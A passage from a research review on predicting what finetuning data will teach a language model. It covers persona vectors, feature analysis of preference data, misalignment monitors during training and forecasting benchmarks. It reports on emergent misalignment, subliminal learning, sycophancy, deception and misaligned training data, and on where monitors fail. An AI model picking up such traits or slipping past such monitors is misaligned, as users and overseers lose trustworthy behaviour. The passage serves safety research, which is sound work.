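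To use one of these lines, a developer must finetune the model, measure its behaviour in the training domain, and estimate α and β from other models that have already been finetuned. Those other models would be unnecessary if the distance between two domains in the original model predicted the line that connects them. Testing this would be a natural next step, because it would show whether distance can predict how much a behaviour spreads as well as where.

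## Projecting the data onto traits: what a dataset will teach

A metric has to use the training answers to predict what a dataset will teach, but the distance that Li and colleagues measure leaves them out. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed a metric that includes them in *Persona Vectors*. They find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and measure how much farther the training answers lie along it than the model's own answers before finetuning.

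### From contrasting answers to a score

The method starts with the name of a trait and a short description of it. A language model then writes pairs of opposing system prompts, along with questions whose answers can reveal the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes a pair for "evil" in which the first prompt tells the model to harm and manipulate people, and the second tells it to be kind and promote human wellbeing.

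The model answers each question under both prompts, and a judge model discards answers that did not follow the prompt. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, at one layer. If h⁺ is the mean for answers that show the trait and h⁻ the mean for the opposing answers, the persona vector is

v = h⁺ − h⁻.

To score a dataset of N prompts xᵢ with answers yᵢ, the original model first writes its own answer y′ᵢ to each prompt. Let a(x, y) be the average activation over the answer y. The projection difference is

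ΔP = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, y′ᵢ)] · v/‖v‖.

For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, with h⁺ = (5, 2) and h⁻ = (2, −2). Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v/‖v‖ = (0.6, 0.8). If the two answers in a small dataset have activations (3, 1) and (2, 4), they project to 2.6 and 4.4. If the model's own answers have activations (2, 0) and (1, 1), they project to 1.2 and 1.4. The differences are 1.4 and 3.0, and ΔP is their average, 2.2.

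The subtraction matters because some subjects score high no matter who writes the answers. A dataset of horror stories might project to 6.0 on average, well above the 3.5 in the example. But if the model's own horror stories project to 5.9, ΔP is only 0.1, and finetuning has little to change. The gap G in Ren and Sutherland's learning equation likewise vanishes when the model would already have given the supplied answer. ΔP should also fall if the training prompts ask for the trait, as in inoculation prompting, because the model's own answers would then show it too.

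In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) made 20 datasets of wrong answers, with five levels of wrongness in each of four subjects (mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports), and projected the answers onto eight traits without the subtraction. Within a subject, the projection onto dishonesty usually rose with wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Across all 20 datasets, however, that projection had a correlation of only 0.05 with the misalignment measured after finetuning, because the four subjects started from different baselines. The correlation was higher for overconfidence (0.55) and machiavellianism (0.78).

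Generating an answer to every training prompt takes computing time. *DataShield* (2026), a method for filtering finetuning data, instead subtracts the activation at the last token of the prompt and projects the difference onto a direction for compliance with requests. In three models, this projection correlated with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers in various datasets were. This confirms that the projection reflects how compliant the answers are, but not that a model will learn compliance from them.

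All these scores also assume that a direction extracted before finetuning still represents the same trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, could still steer the finished chat model. This supports the assumption, because a direction that survives most of pretraining and all of chat training will probably survive a short finetuning run.

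### Tests on finetuned models

Chen, Arditi and colleagues finetuned two chat models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on many datasets. Some datasets openly showed evil, sycophancy or hallucination, while others contained mistakes in fields such as medicine, code and mathematics. After finetuning, the shift in a model's activations along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed that trait. Shifts along other traits' vectors correlated with it at 0.34 to 0.86, so some of the correlation comes from a general change for the worse. The projection difference, which can be computed without finetuning, also correlated strongly with the trait scores after finetuning. But they had built the datasets in graded levels of severity, and such wide variation makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be with ordinary finetuning datasets.

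They also tested the score on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats between users and various chatbots. They finetuned models on the samples with the highest projection differences, on those with the lowest, and on random ones. The high-scoring samples strengthened the trait more than the random ones did, and the low-scoring samples weakened it. Some of the effect remained after a language model had filtered out samples that openly showed the trait. The samples that scored high for sycophancy included requests for romantic role-play, and those that scored high for hallucination included answers to questions too vague to answer well. The score can therefore find data that a reader would not flag. However, testing on the two extremes of a million chats favours the score, and most real datasets will lie somewhere between them.

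Villegas-Suarez and colleagues set a harder test, in which two datasets contain the same false claim. They chose 12 facts that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model knew, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and had a model write answers that assumed the opposite. For one dataset, they used the system prompt to tell this model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the other, they used it to describe a world in which the false claim was true. They removed these prompts before finetuning, so the datasets differed only in the answers. Models trained on the deliberately incorrect answers became more misaligned for at least 11 of the 12 facts.

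The persona vectors did not predict this difference. From each false dataset's projection, the researchers subtracted the projection of a matching dataset with the true fact, which should be close to what the model would have written itself. Both false datasets scored higher than the true one on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but they scored about the same as each other on all eight traits. Misalignment did track how strongly the finetuned model still represented the true fact internally. The correlation was 0.96 among models trained on the deliberately incorrect answers, but this measurement is possible only after finetuning.

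A more basic limit of this kind of score is that it depends only on the data and the original model. Soligo and colleagues trained a narrow and a general solution on the same bad medical answers, and both would have exactly the same projection difference. At best, the score predicts what a model will learn from the data with ordinary training settings.

### Estimating the size of the change

The projection difference has no natural unit, so to turn it into a rate of bad behaviour, a developer would first need to finetune the same model on several other datasets and compare their scores with the resulting rates. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict the rate directly. They average the original model's activations at the last token of each training example, multiply the average by a number α, and add it to the model's activations while it answers test questions.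 Their forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour.

They tested this on data for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from harmless-looking examples that contain no reference to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Original model | Forecast | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
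| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK look good, but the researchers tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. A forecaster could not pick the best value without knowing the answer. The forecast for Reagan is in the right direction but far too small, and the one for New York City is in the wrong direction. Finetuning on ordinary data without the bias also reduced the model's preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the drop probably has little to do with the hidden preference. Adding an average activation does not reproduce such general effects of training.

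The method did no better at distinguishing insecure code from secure code. Unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 45.40% after finetuning on insecure code, close to the forecast of 44.85%. However, they rose to 47.85% after finetuning on secure code, for which the forecast was almost the same (45.05%). A forecast took only between a tenth and about a quarter of the GPU time of finetuning, but the tester has to ask the right question, and only someone who suspects a bias about animals would ask the model for its favourite animal.

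### Ranking hundreds of values

Scoring many traits at once reduces the need to guess the right one. A 2026 study of how finetuning changes a model's values scored up to 265 of them, such as trauma responsiveness, luxury and respect for intellectual property. It used 43,960 requests that each put two values in conflict. A judge model rated how far each answer favoured either value, and a statistical model combined these ratings into one score per value, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The researchers tried to predict from the data alone which scores would rise most and which would fall most.

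They represented each training example i by a vector gᵢ and each value j by a vector vⱼ, taken from example answers that favour the value. The prediction for value j is the average of gᵢ·vⱼ over the dataset. They compared three choices of gᵢ:

- the change in the model's activations that would reduce the training loss fastest, which is the negative gradient;
- a difference in activations, between the supplied answer and the model's own for supervised finetuning, or between the preferred and the rejected answer for DPO;
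- the same kind of difference between text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text.

The value vectors share a large component that many datasets point along, so a positive average alone does not mean that a value will rise. The researchers therefore used the averages only to rank the values against one another.

The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was positive for most models and methods. Text embeddings worked better for supervised finetuning, while activations gave the more consistent signal overall. In an exception relevant to emergent misalignment, finetuning on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. The embeddings did not predict this because they captured only ordinary programming requests, but the activations gave a moderate correlation, so forecasts for narrow data may need to account for how the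 model itself represents the data. A random 1% of a dataset gave about the same predictions as all of it, so the relevant signal seems to be spread through the examples, and the method needs little compute.

But the 265 values are far from independent tests. For many of them, the answers that most favour the value are refusals. If a model learns to refuse more often, its scores on all these values will move together, and a method that detects only this change will get much of the ranking right. When the researchers rewrote the test to contain no refusals, the predictions still had some success, but the safety-related values still tended to move together. In most cases, then, the method may be predicting little more than whether a model will become more or less cautious, which is useful but much less informative than 265 independent predictions would be.

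The method failed most clearly on a preference dataset about harmlessness. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. The model became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than its own. Suppose the model's own answers score 5 for safety, the preferred ones 1 and the rejected ones −1. The preferred answers are then 2 points safer than the rejected ones but 4 points less safe than the model's own. DPO depends on both comparisons, but the study's formula for DPO only compared preferred answers with rejected ones.

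A model's starting point also affects how much it changes. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of OLMo's preference data, the changes in values became larger and easier to predict, even though the two answers in each pair were as far apart as before. Making this model more cautious was apparently easier than making it less cautious. The method ranks changes but cannot estimate their size, so it could not have predicted how openly misaligned the models finetuned on bad advice would become. The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive".

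### What a preference dataset promotes

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire look for the behaviours that DPO will strengthen, without choosing them in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a discussion of scripture. They group features that tend to be active together and check whether each group is more common in the preferred or the rejected answers.

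For a preference pair i and a feature, let b be 1 if the feature is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging b over a group m of features gives u(i, m). For a cluster k of similar preference pairs, the researchers compute

Δ(k, m) = average of u(i, m) inside k − average of u(i, m) outside k.

If u averages 0.20 inside a cluster and 0.15 elsewhere, Δ is 0.05. We subtract the average elsewhere because preferred answers may be longer than rejected ones, which would make almost every feature look preferred. Another model then reads examples from the most striking clusters and describes them.

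The main test in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the public preference dataset behind recent OLMo models. For each group of features, the predictor is how much more common the group is in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and the outcome is how much more common it becomes in the model's own answers to Dolci prompts after DPO. Goodfire reports that its predictions hold up "at R² = 0.9 against what the model actually learns", meaning that the predictor accounts for 90% of the variation in the outcome.

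The agreement is not trivial, because Ren and Sutherland found that DPO can make even the preferred answers less likely. But the result is narrower than the company's wording suggests. The prompts come from the training dataset, so the figure does not measure whether behaviour will spread to other kinds of prompt, as it surprisingly does in emergent misalignment. The method also uses the same autoencoder to predict changes and to measure them, so a change that the autoencoder's features miss would not count against the method. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to the small size of the clusters, many of which contain only about 0.1% of the data.

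Separate tests support some of the predictions. The method showed that many pairs in Dolci reward compliance with unsafe requests, often when a fictional setting makes the request look acceptable. On standard safety benchmarks, models trained on Dolci with DPO complied with harmful requests more often than before. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general decline in refusals. The value-change study used a different measure and found the same decline in safety during the DPO stage of an OLMo model.

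The predictions for particular contexts include some that few testers would have thought to check. Dolci teaches the model to praise users who ask pseudo-profound physics questions, although the model's scores on general sycophancy tests barely change. It also teaches the model to add links to answers on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. One cluster consists of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers contain the scene, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. These discoveries are perhaps the best argument for the method, because finding them with a persona vector or an ordinary test would have required someone to think of the behaviour first.

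To test whether they could prevent a behaviour, the researchers planted five traits in the data, including overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a standard set of tasks. Several interventions greatly reduced the planted traits. Since the researchers knew each trait and extracted a direction for it from separate examples, the experiment is a better test of removing known traits than of discovering unknown ones.

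Behaviours that were already in the data were harder to remove. One intervention, reward shaping, replaces the training reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the strength of the correction. It improved refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the best interventions reduced the invented links, the praise in physics, the fan fiction and a fourth behaviour (recognising which benchmark a question came from), but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced others too.

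Filtering out the fan-fiction examples did not fully stop DPO from strengthening that behaviour. The researchers later found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the data for supervised finetuning, an earlier stage of training. Other examples that reward related behaviour may have led DPO to amplify a tendency the model already had. Forecasts based on each dataset separately could miss such interactions.

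Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its platform for companies that train models, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It argues that a language model reading the data has to guess what training will teach, whereas Goodfire's method measures this directly. Comparing the two would require both to forecast the same changes on prompts unlike the training data, so the R² of 0.9 does not show which is better.

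### Attribution after training

Data attribution works in the opposite direction. It starts from a behaviour that a trained model shows and ranks the training examples by how much they contributed to it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies this to OLMo 2's preference dataset of 378,341 pairs. It traces one unwanted behaviour, in which a distracting element in the prompt leads the model to comply with a harmful request. It covers only this behaviour because each proper check required repeating the entire DPO run.

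A developer can use such a ranking to repair a model by removing the top examples and training again, but the ranking does not show why the behaviour arose. Suppose three examples push a behaviour by +3, +1 and −2, so it rises by 2 in total. If the last push were −6, the behaviour would fall by 2, but the same example would still rank first. The ranking therefore has a top example even when training made the behaviour rarer.

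In the value-change study, DPO taught an OLMo model to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The training pair that attribution ranked highest preferred a compliant answer, as expected. The pair ranked lowest preferred a refusal, but the ranking doesn't explain why pairs like it failed to prevent the behaviour. A prediction has to weigh all the examples against one another before anyone knows which behaviour to trace. Adding up the contributions to a chosen behaviour over the whole dataset turns attribution into prediction, much as the study averaged projections for each value. The result then depends on whether the contributions are additive, and someone still has to choose the behaviours.

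### Monitoring during training

A developer can also start the finetuning run and watch the model's activations for signs of trouble. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extract directions for seven traits from the original model, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The procedure resembles that for persona vectors, except that it reads the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations. If h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k and dₜ is the unit vector for trait t, the drift along the trait is

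(h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ.

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor, a statistical model that estimates the current rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. They fitted one for each of four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using finetuning runs on four datasets, and tested it on three other datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 5 of 251 safe ones. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one, was 0.989.

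A monitor with only a persona vector for evil missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones. A control experiment suggests why monitoring several traits helps. The researchers finetuned each model on harmful and on harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless answers caused 72% as much drift as the harmful ones, although the model stayed aligned. The monitor that used the full pattern of seven drifts estimated a misalignment rate only 21% as high for the harmless answers as for the harmful ones. Finetuning can evidently move a model far along these directions without making it misaligned, so the size of the drift alone is a poor predictor of misalignment.

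These results show that activations can substitute for behavioural tests but give little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised an alarm before the model crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The monitor is mainly a way to decide, with less effort, when to run a full set of tests. It allows developers to intervene partway through a bad run, but usually not before the model crosses the threshold.

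The monitor also has to be fitted on earlier runs that went wrong. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld the harmful-advice datasets from the fitting, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also withheld the extreme-sports data, which left few examples of misaligned models, it missed 68%. Without refitting, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about 22% when the researchers switched from LoRA adapters to full finetuning. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, and refitting did not make it reliable. A company that often finetunes the same model in the same way could reuse a fitted monitor for many runs, but for a single unusual run, it would be simpler to test the checkpoints directly.

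## Forecasts made by reading the data

Persona vectors and trait monitors need a model's activations, which outsiders cannot read in proprietary models such as GPT-4.1. But anyone with the training data can read it and try to forecast its effects. Researchers who were surveyed before the first paper on emergent misalignment came out found its results highly surprising, but a forecaster who knows those results might recognise the next dangerous dataset. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can make such forecasts.

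### The forecasting questions

AlignmentForecastBench is a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, each about whether finetuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure more common. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and excessive refusal.

Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one domain, such as sycophantic business advice or medical answers with invented statistics. The researchers kept only examples that one model recognised as showing the failure and that a safety monitor would not flag. Six more datasets contain correct answers to factual questions. The other sixteen are samples of two public chat datasets, Dolci and UltraChat. In most of these sixteen, 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples show a failure.

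To measure each failure mode, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option out of four. Each model answers every question 20 times, and its failure rate is the share of answers that pick the misaligned option. A failure counts as having emerged only if the increase in this rate passes two tests. The first, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares the finetuned model with the original question by question and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls by more than chance would explain. With 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can pass. The second test therefore requires the average increase to exceed

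τ = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six factual datasets cause in the same model and failure mode. The researchers set K separately for each model so that no more than about 5% of the changes from harmless data would exceed τ. Suppose the factual datasets raise a model's sycophancy by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. Only an increase of more than 1 point would then count. This rule filters out general effects of finetuning, like the one that spoiled the forecast for New York City by Wang, Xu and colleagues.

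A failure can emerge in this sense without being severe. The original models picked the misaligned option only about 3% of the time, and in 15% of the cases counted as emerged, excluding the factual datasets, that rate rose by less than one percentage point.

For the test, the researchers held out nine datasets and the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Every test question pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset, similar to a developer training a new model on new data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions (22%). However, these questions come from only 27 finetuning runs, and six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat, so the test is less varied than one would expect from 426 questions.

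### Asking a model directly

Chen and colleagues asked 17 frontier models for the probability that a failure would emerge. The prompt contained a definition of the failure mode with sample questions, 100 training examples, a description of the target model with its initial failure rates, and the two-part rule in words. The forecasts had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and the best came from Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also measured balanced accuracy, the share of yes-or-no forecasts that were right when the test was resampled so that the failure emerged in half of the questions. Guessing scores 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. Showing more than 100 training examples did not help the two models that were tested with up to 350.

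The forecasters may have done poorly partly because they did not know which failures are common. Ranking the test questions only by how often each failure mode had emerged in earlier runs, without using the dataset, gives an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the 17 models achieved.

Three frontier models made much better forecasts when the prompt also showed what had happened to weaker models finetuned on the same dataset. Their AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from adding the first weaker model's results. A developer could therefore test the data on one small, cheap model before finetuning a large one. But this could miss failures that appear only in larger models, as misalignment from insecure code mostly did in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

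In the benchmark, target models that forecast the results of their own finetuning had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than chance, even though they may have information about themselves that other forecasters lack. They were weaker models than the other forecasters, so they may just be bad at forecasting.

Some evidence suggests that models have an advantage in predicting their own current behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models finetuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models finetuned to predict it. It also describes a reply arguing that models predict any similar model well, and that each model is most similar to itself. Either way, a model that can predict its current behaviour may not be able to predict how training would change it.

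Training a forecaster on past results helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues finetuned Inkling, an open model, on questions from the weaker models, with the outcome as the answer, and its AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.682. A version trained to reason before forecasting reached only 0.542, but this was not a fair test of reasoning. They trained that version on the model's own successful forecasts, which rarely came from cases where a failure emerged, so only 12% of its training examples were positive.

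### Four inputs and a formula

The best forecaster in the study splits the task into parts. It uses four numbers, all available before the target model is finetuned on the new data:

- α, how often the failure mode emerged in earlier finetuning runs on other models and datasets;
- γ, a score for how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure;
- B, the highest γ that the dataset receives for any failure mode, which serves as a measure of how broadly it corrupts a model;
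- b, the target model's failure rate before finetuning.

To compute γ, GPT-5 searches the dataset, samples 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report, some raw examples and the definition of the failure mode, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The researchers average five such scores.

A logistic regression, fitted to the results of the weaker models, combines the four numbers. After rescaling each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training questions, it computes

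log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

If all four inputs are average, the forecast is 12%. If B and γ are both one standard deviation above average, it is 48%.

This decomposed forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801, which means that, given one failure that emerged and one that did not, it ranked the one that emerged higher about 80% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 69.7%. Failures naturally emerge at a rate of 22%, so a larger share of its alarms would be false in practice than in the balanced test.

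The forecaster's Brier score was 0.134. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the failure emerges and 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Always answering 22%, the overall rate at which failures emerged, would score 0.173, and the forecaster's score is a little under a quarter lower than that.

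When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers in its prompt, it ranked the questions almost as well (0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%. The regression seems to help mainly by learning from past outcomes how large the probabilities should be. Frontier models also have trouble with magnitudes when they forecast training loss. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave models the loss curve of a finetuning run up to a cutoff and asked how it would end. On runs with several passes through the data, Claude Opus 5 predicted a median of 0.67 times the actual remaining decline from the curve alone. When the prompt also gave the number of passes, it predicted 2.71 times the actual decline. Nearly all its explanations then mentioned memorisation or overfitting, which was relevant, but it greatly overestimated the effect.

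The decomposed forecaster's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 when the researchers excluded the smallest increases or raised the threshold. It varied more with the choice of test models and datasets, ranging from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random splits that held out both, with a median of 0.82.

### What reading the data contributes

Chen and colleagues removed some of the regression's inputs and refitted it to find out which inputs matter. They fitted every version in this comparison, including the full one, on slightly less data, so the full version scores 0.797 here. They also computed the AUROC separately for each failure mode and each dataset, and averaged the results.

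| Inputs | All questions | Within a failure mode | Within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| α and b | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| α, b and B | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Across all questions, α matters most, and removing it lowers the AUROC to 0.655. But α is the same for every dataset within a failure mode, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5, and it can't help a developer predict which of several datasets will make a model sycophantic. Adding B, which comes from reading the data, raises the AUROC within a failure mode from 0.700 to 0.800.

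Chen and colleagues attribute all of the forecaster's ability to discriminate within a failure mode to reading the data. Their figures suggest that reading contributes less than that, because b alone raises the score from 0.500 to 0.700. For a given failure mode, b depends only on the model, so it can separate models but not datasets. It may also partly reflect which datasets the researchers used with each model, since they did not try every combination. Testing how well the forecaster screens datasets would require holding both the failure mode and the model fixed.

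The last column shows a more important limit, which is that reading a given dataset hardly improves the forecast of which failures will emerge. The forecaster does about as well by assuming that common failures will emerge and rare ones will not. Dropping γ, the score for the specific failure, loses nothing because γ has a correlation of 0.97 with B. Evidently the readers gave a dataset much the same score whatever failure they were asked about. The forecaster can therefore identify a dataset as corrupting, but it can predict little about what the dataset will teach. This limit matters because the models of Domingues and colleagues misbehaved in very different ways at similar overall rates.

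It also has little information for predicting when the same dataset will affect two models differently. In the training runs, the failure mode accounted for 8% of the variation in outcomes, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, or from noise in the outcomes. Only b differs between models, and its effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for many questions sharing a dataset. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their method as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

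### Filtering with the forecasts

A forecast that can identify a hazardous dataset might also help to clean it. Chen and colleagues used the forecaster to name the failures a dataset is likely to cause, then gave its forecasts and reasons to a classifier that read each example and removed those showing any of these failures. They repeated this until no failure mode looked riskier than it would with harmless data.

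The first test of the classifier used a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and deliberately poor coding help. Without the forecasts, the classifier found 2% of the poor coding answers. A more neutrally worded prompt raised this to 9%, and the forecasts raised it to 21%.

The researchers then filtered 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations, none of which OpenAI's moderation had flagged, and the filter removed 244. As a control, they removed 244 conversations at random. The table shows the average increase in the failure rate after finetuning, in percentage points, with decreases counted as zero.

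| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced the increase in all three models, and slightly in a fourth (Qwen3.5-9B). But removing random conversations reduced the increase more in GPT-4.1 and, for no obvious reason, doubled it in Qwen3.5-4B. These large effects suggest that results vary considerably between training runs, which makes the small reductions from filtering in the larger models hard to interpret. The researchers consider a change of half a percentage point too small to matter, and only the reduction in Qwen3.5-4B is well above that.

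Filtering had more room to help when a tenth of the conversations were replaced with sycophantic business advice. It then reduced the increase by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% in Nemotron.

These results all come from multiple-choice questions. To test behaviour more realistically, the researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds long conversations with another and a judge scores how concerning the second model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82. It averaged 2.95 after finetuning on the unfiltered conversations and 2.91 after finetuning on the filtered ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Filtering also showed no benefit when conversations were limited to 10 turns instead of 30. Either UltraChat contains too little harmful material for filtering to matter, or the multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to behaviour in conversation.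 The audit results don't establish which explanation is right, but if it is the second, the forecasts are also predicting the wrong thing.

### Examples in the prompt as a stand-in for finetuning

A forecaster can also put some of the training examples in the original model's prompt, which imitates the training through in-context learning and requires no explicit judgement. Graham and colleagues did this with their slanted economics answers.

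In-context learning and finetuning can generalise very differently. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on facts that link a name with a description. When a fact was in the prompt, nearly all the models could state it in reverse order almost every time, but a small GPT-3 model finetuned on such facts never could. In this case, a forecast based on in-context learning would overstate how far finetuning generalises.

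With emergent misalignment, the error usually goes the other way. Examples often change a model less in its prompt than in training, as happened with those economics answers. This depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the examples. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when harmful examples in the prompt were presented as behaviour to continue, they made Gemini and Grok models broadly misaligned, but not GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

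*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by teaching 18 open models artificial languages, each defined by a grammar over a few symbols. The test was whether a model assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to strings with one error. Given the same examples, most models did better after finetuning than with the examples in the prompt. On related languages with altered grammar rules, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

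But a model can learn different things from finetuning and from examples in the prompt, even when the average scores are equal. Ghosh and colleagues also compared which strings were easy or hard for the model under each method. The results agreed to some extent, with correlations below 0.8, and the agreement tended to weaken as the number of examples grew. If language models behave similarly with ordinary text, examples in the prompt would predict the results of a brief finetuning run better than those of a long one. That is uncertain, because the study used models of at most 13 billion parameters without chat training, and its artificial languages have no meaning that could link one domain to another.

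### Training a model to predict its own finetuning

In-context learning is a biased forecast of finetuning, so one could try to train the bias away. A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program did this by finetuning a model on the results of earlier finetuning runs, which the researchers call meta-training. They first finetuned a copy of the model on one domain, such as bad career advice, and recorded its answers to questions from another domain, such as finance. They then put examples of the career advice and a finance question in the original model's prompt, and trained it to give the finetuned copy's answer, such as a recommendation to put everything into the stock market. After training on enough such cases, the model should be able to forecast the effect of a new dataset from a few examples.

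For the main experiment, the researchers split 100 domains of advice into two halves and used 2,500 pairs of domains from the first half for meta-training. They tested the predictor on pairs in which the training domain, the question domain or both came from the second half. A judge model scored the predicted and actual answers for evilness from 0 to 100, and the error was the root-mean-square difference between the scores.

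They compared the predictor with the original model given the same examples in its prompt, and with two baselines that used real results. One baseline used how models usually answered in each question domain, regardless of which domain they had been trained on, while the other used only the training domain.

With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, the predictor did worse than these baselines, and after an adjustment for its poor calibration, it beat only the second one. The first baseline was almost perfect, so the training domain made little difference to the model's answers and the predictor had little to learn. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the predictor beat all the baselines on all three kinds of new pair, including pairs where both domains were new.

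This is good evidence that meta-training corrects some of the bias of in-context learning. But all 100 domains consisted of advice, so the predictor may have learned only that bad advice in one area leads to bad advice in others. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who has seen a few cases could make the same forecast.

They therefore repeated the experiment with questions about trivial preferences and beliefs, such as how to apologise or how many books to read in a year. The predictor also did well on these questions with a 14-billion-parameter model, although many connections were still guessable. For instance, a model trained to say it wanted a career as an artist tended to recommend creative activities for stress.

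The meta-trained predictor partly succeeded in one example. A model finetuned to give places such as Gdańsk their former German names answered that Poland suffers most from aggression and that Germany is the aggressor. The original model, with the examples in its prompt, named Ukraine and Russia, while the meta-trained predictor named Belgium and Montenegro. The predictor had learned that finetuning would change the usual answers, but not what the new answers would be.

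Meta-training also changes the model that makes the forecast. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that finetuning models to predict their own behaviour changed that behaviour, so accuracy against the old behaviour overstated how well they predicted the new behaviour. The Fellows study avoids this problem if the developer keeps the predictor separate and finetunes the original model. Another method, from Anthropic, also learns from many finetuned models with known behaviours, but it trains an already finetuned model to describe what it has learned, so it audits models after training rather than forecasting the result.

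The meta-trained predictor has not yet been tested on the cases where a forecast would be most valuable, those that people fail to foresee. The researchers tried to reproduce several, including nine from the work on weird generalisation, but found no surprising generalisation in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They suspect that the models were too small, since the original experiments used much larger ones. The datasets that Ye and colleagues collected might provide a test, because researchers who read them often failed to guess the side effect. But those side effects would have to appear in models small enough to finetune dozens of times for meta-training.

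## Why a good metric can still be a poor predictor

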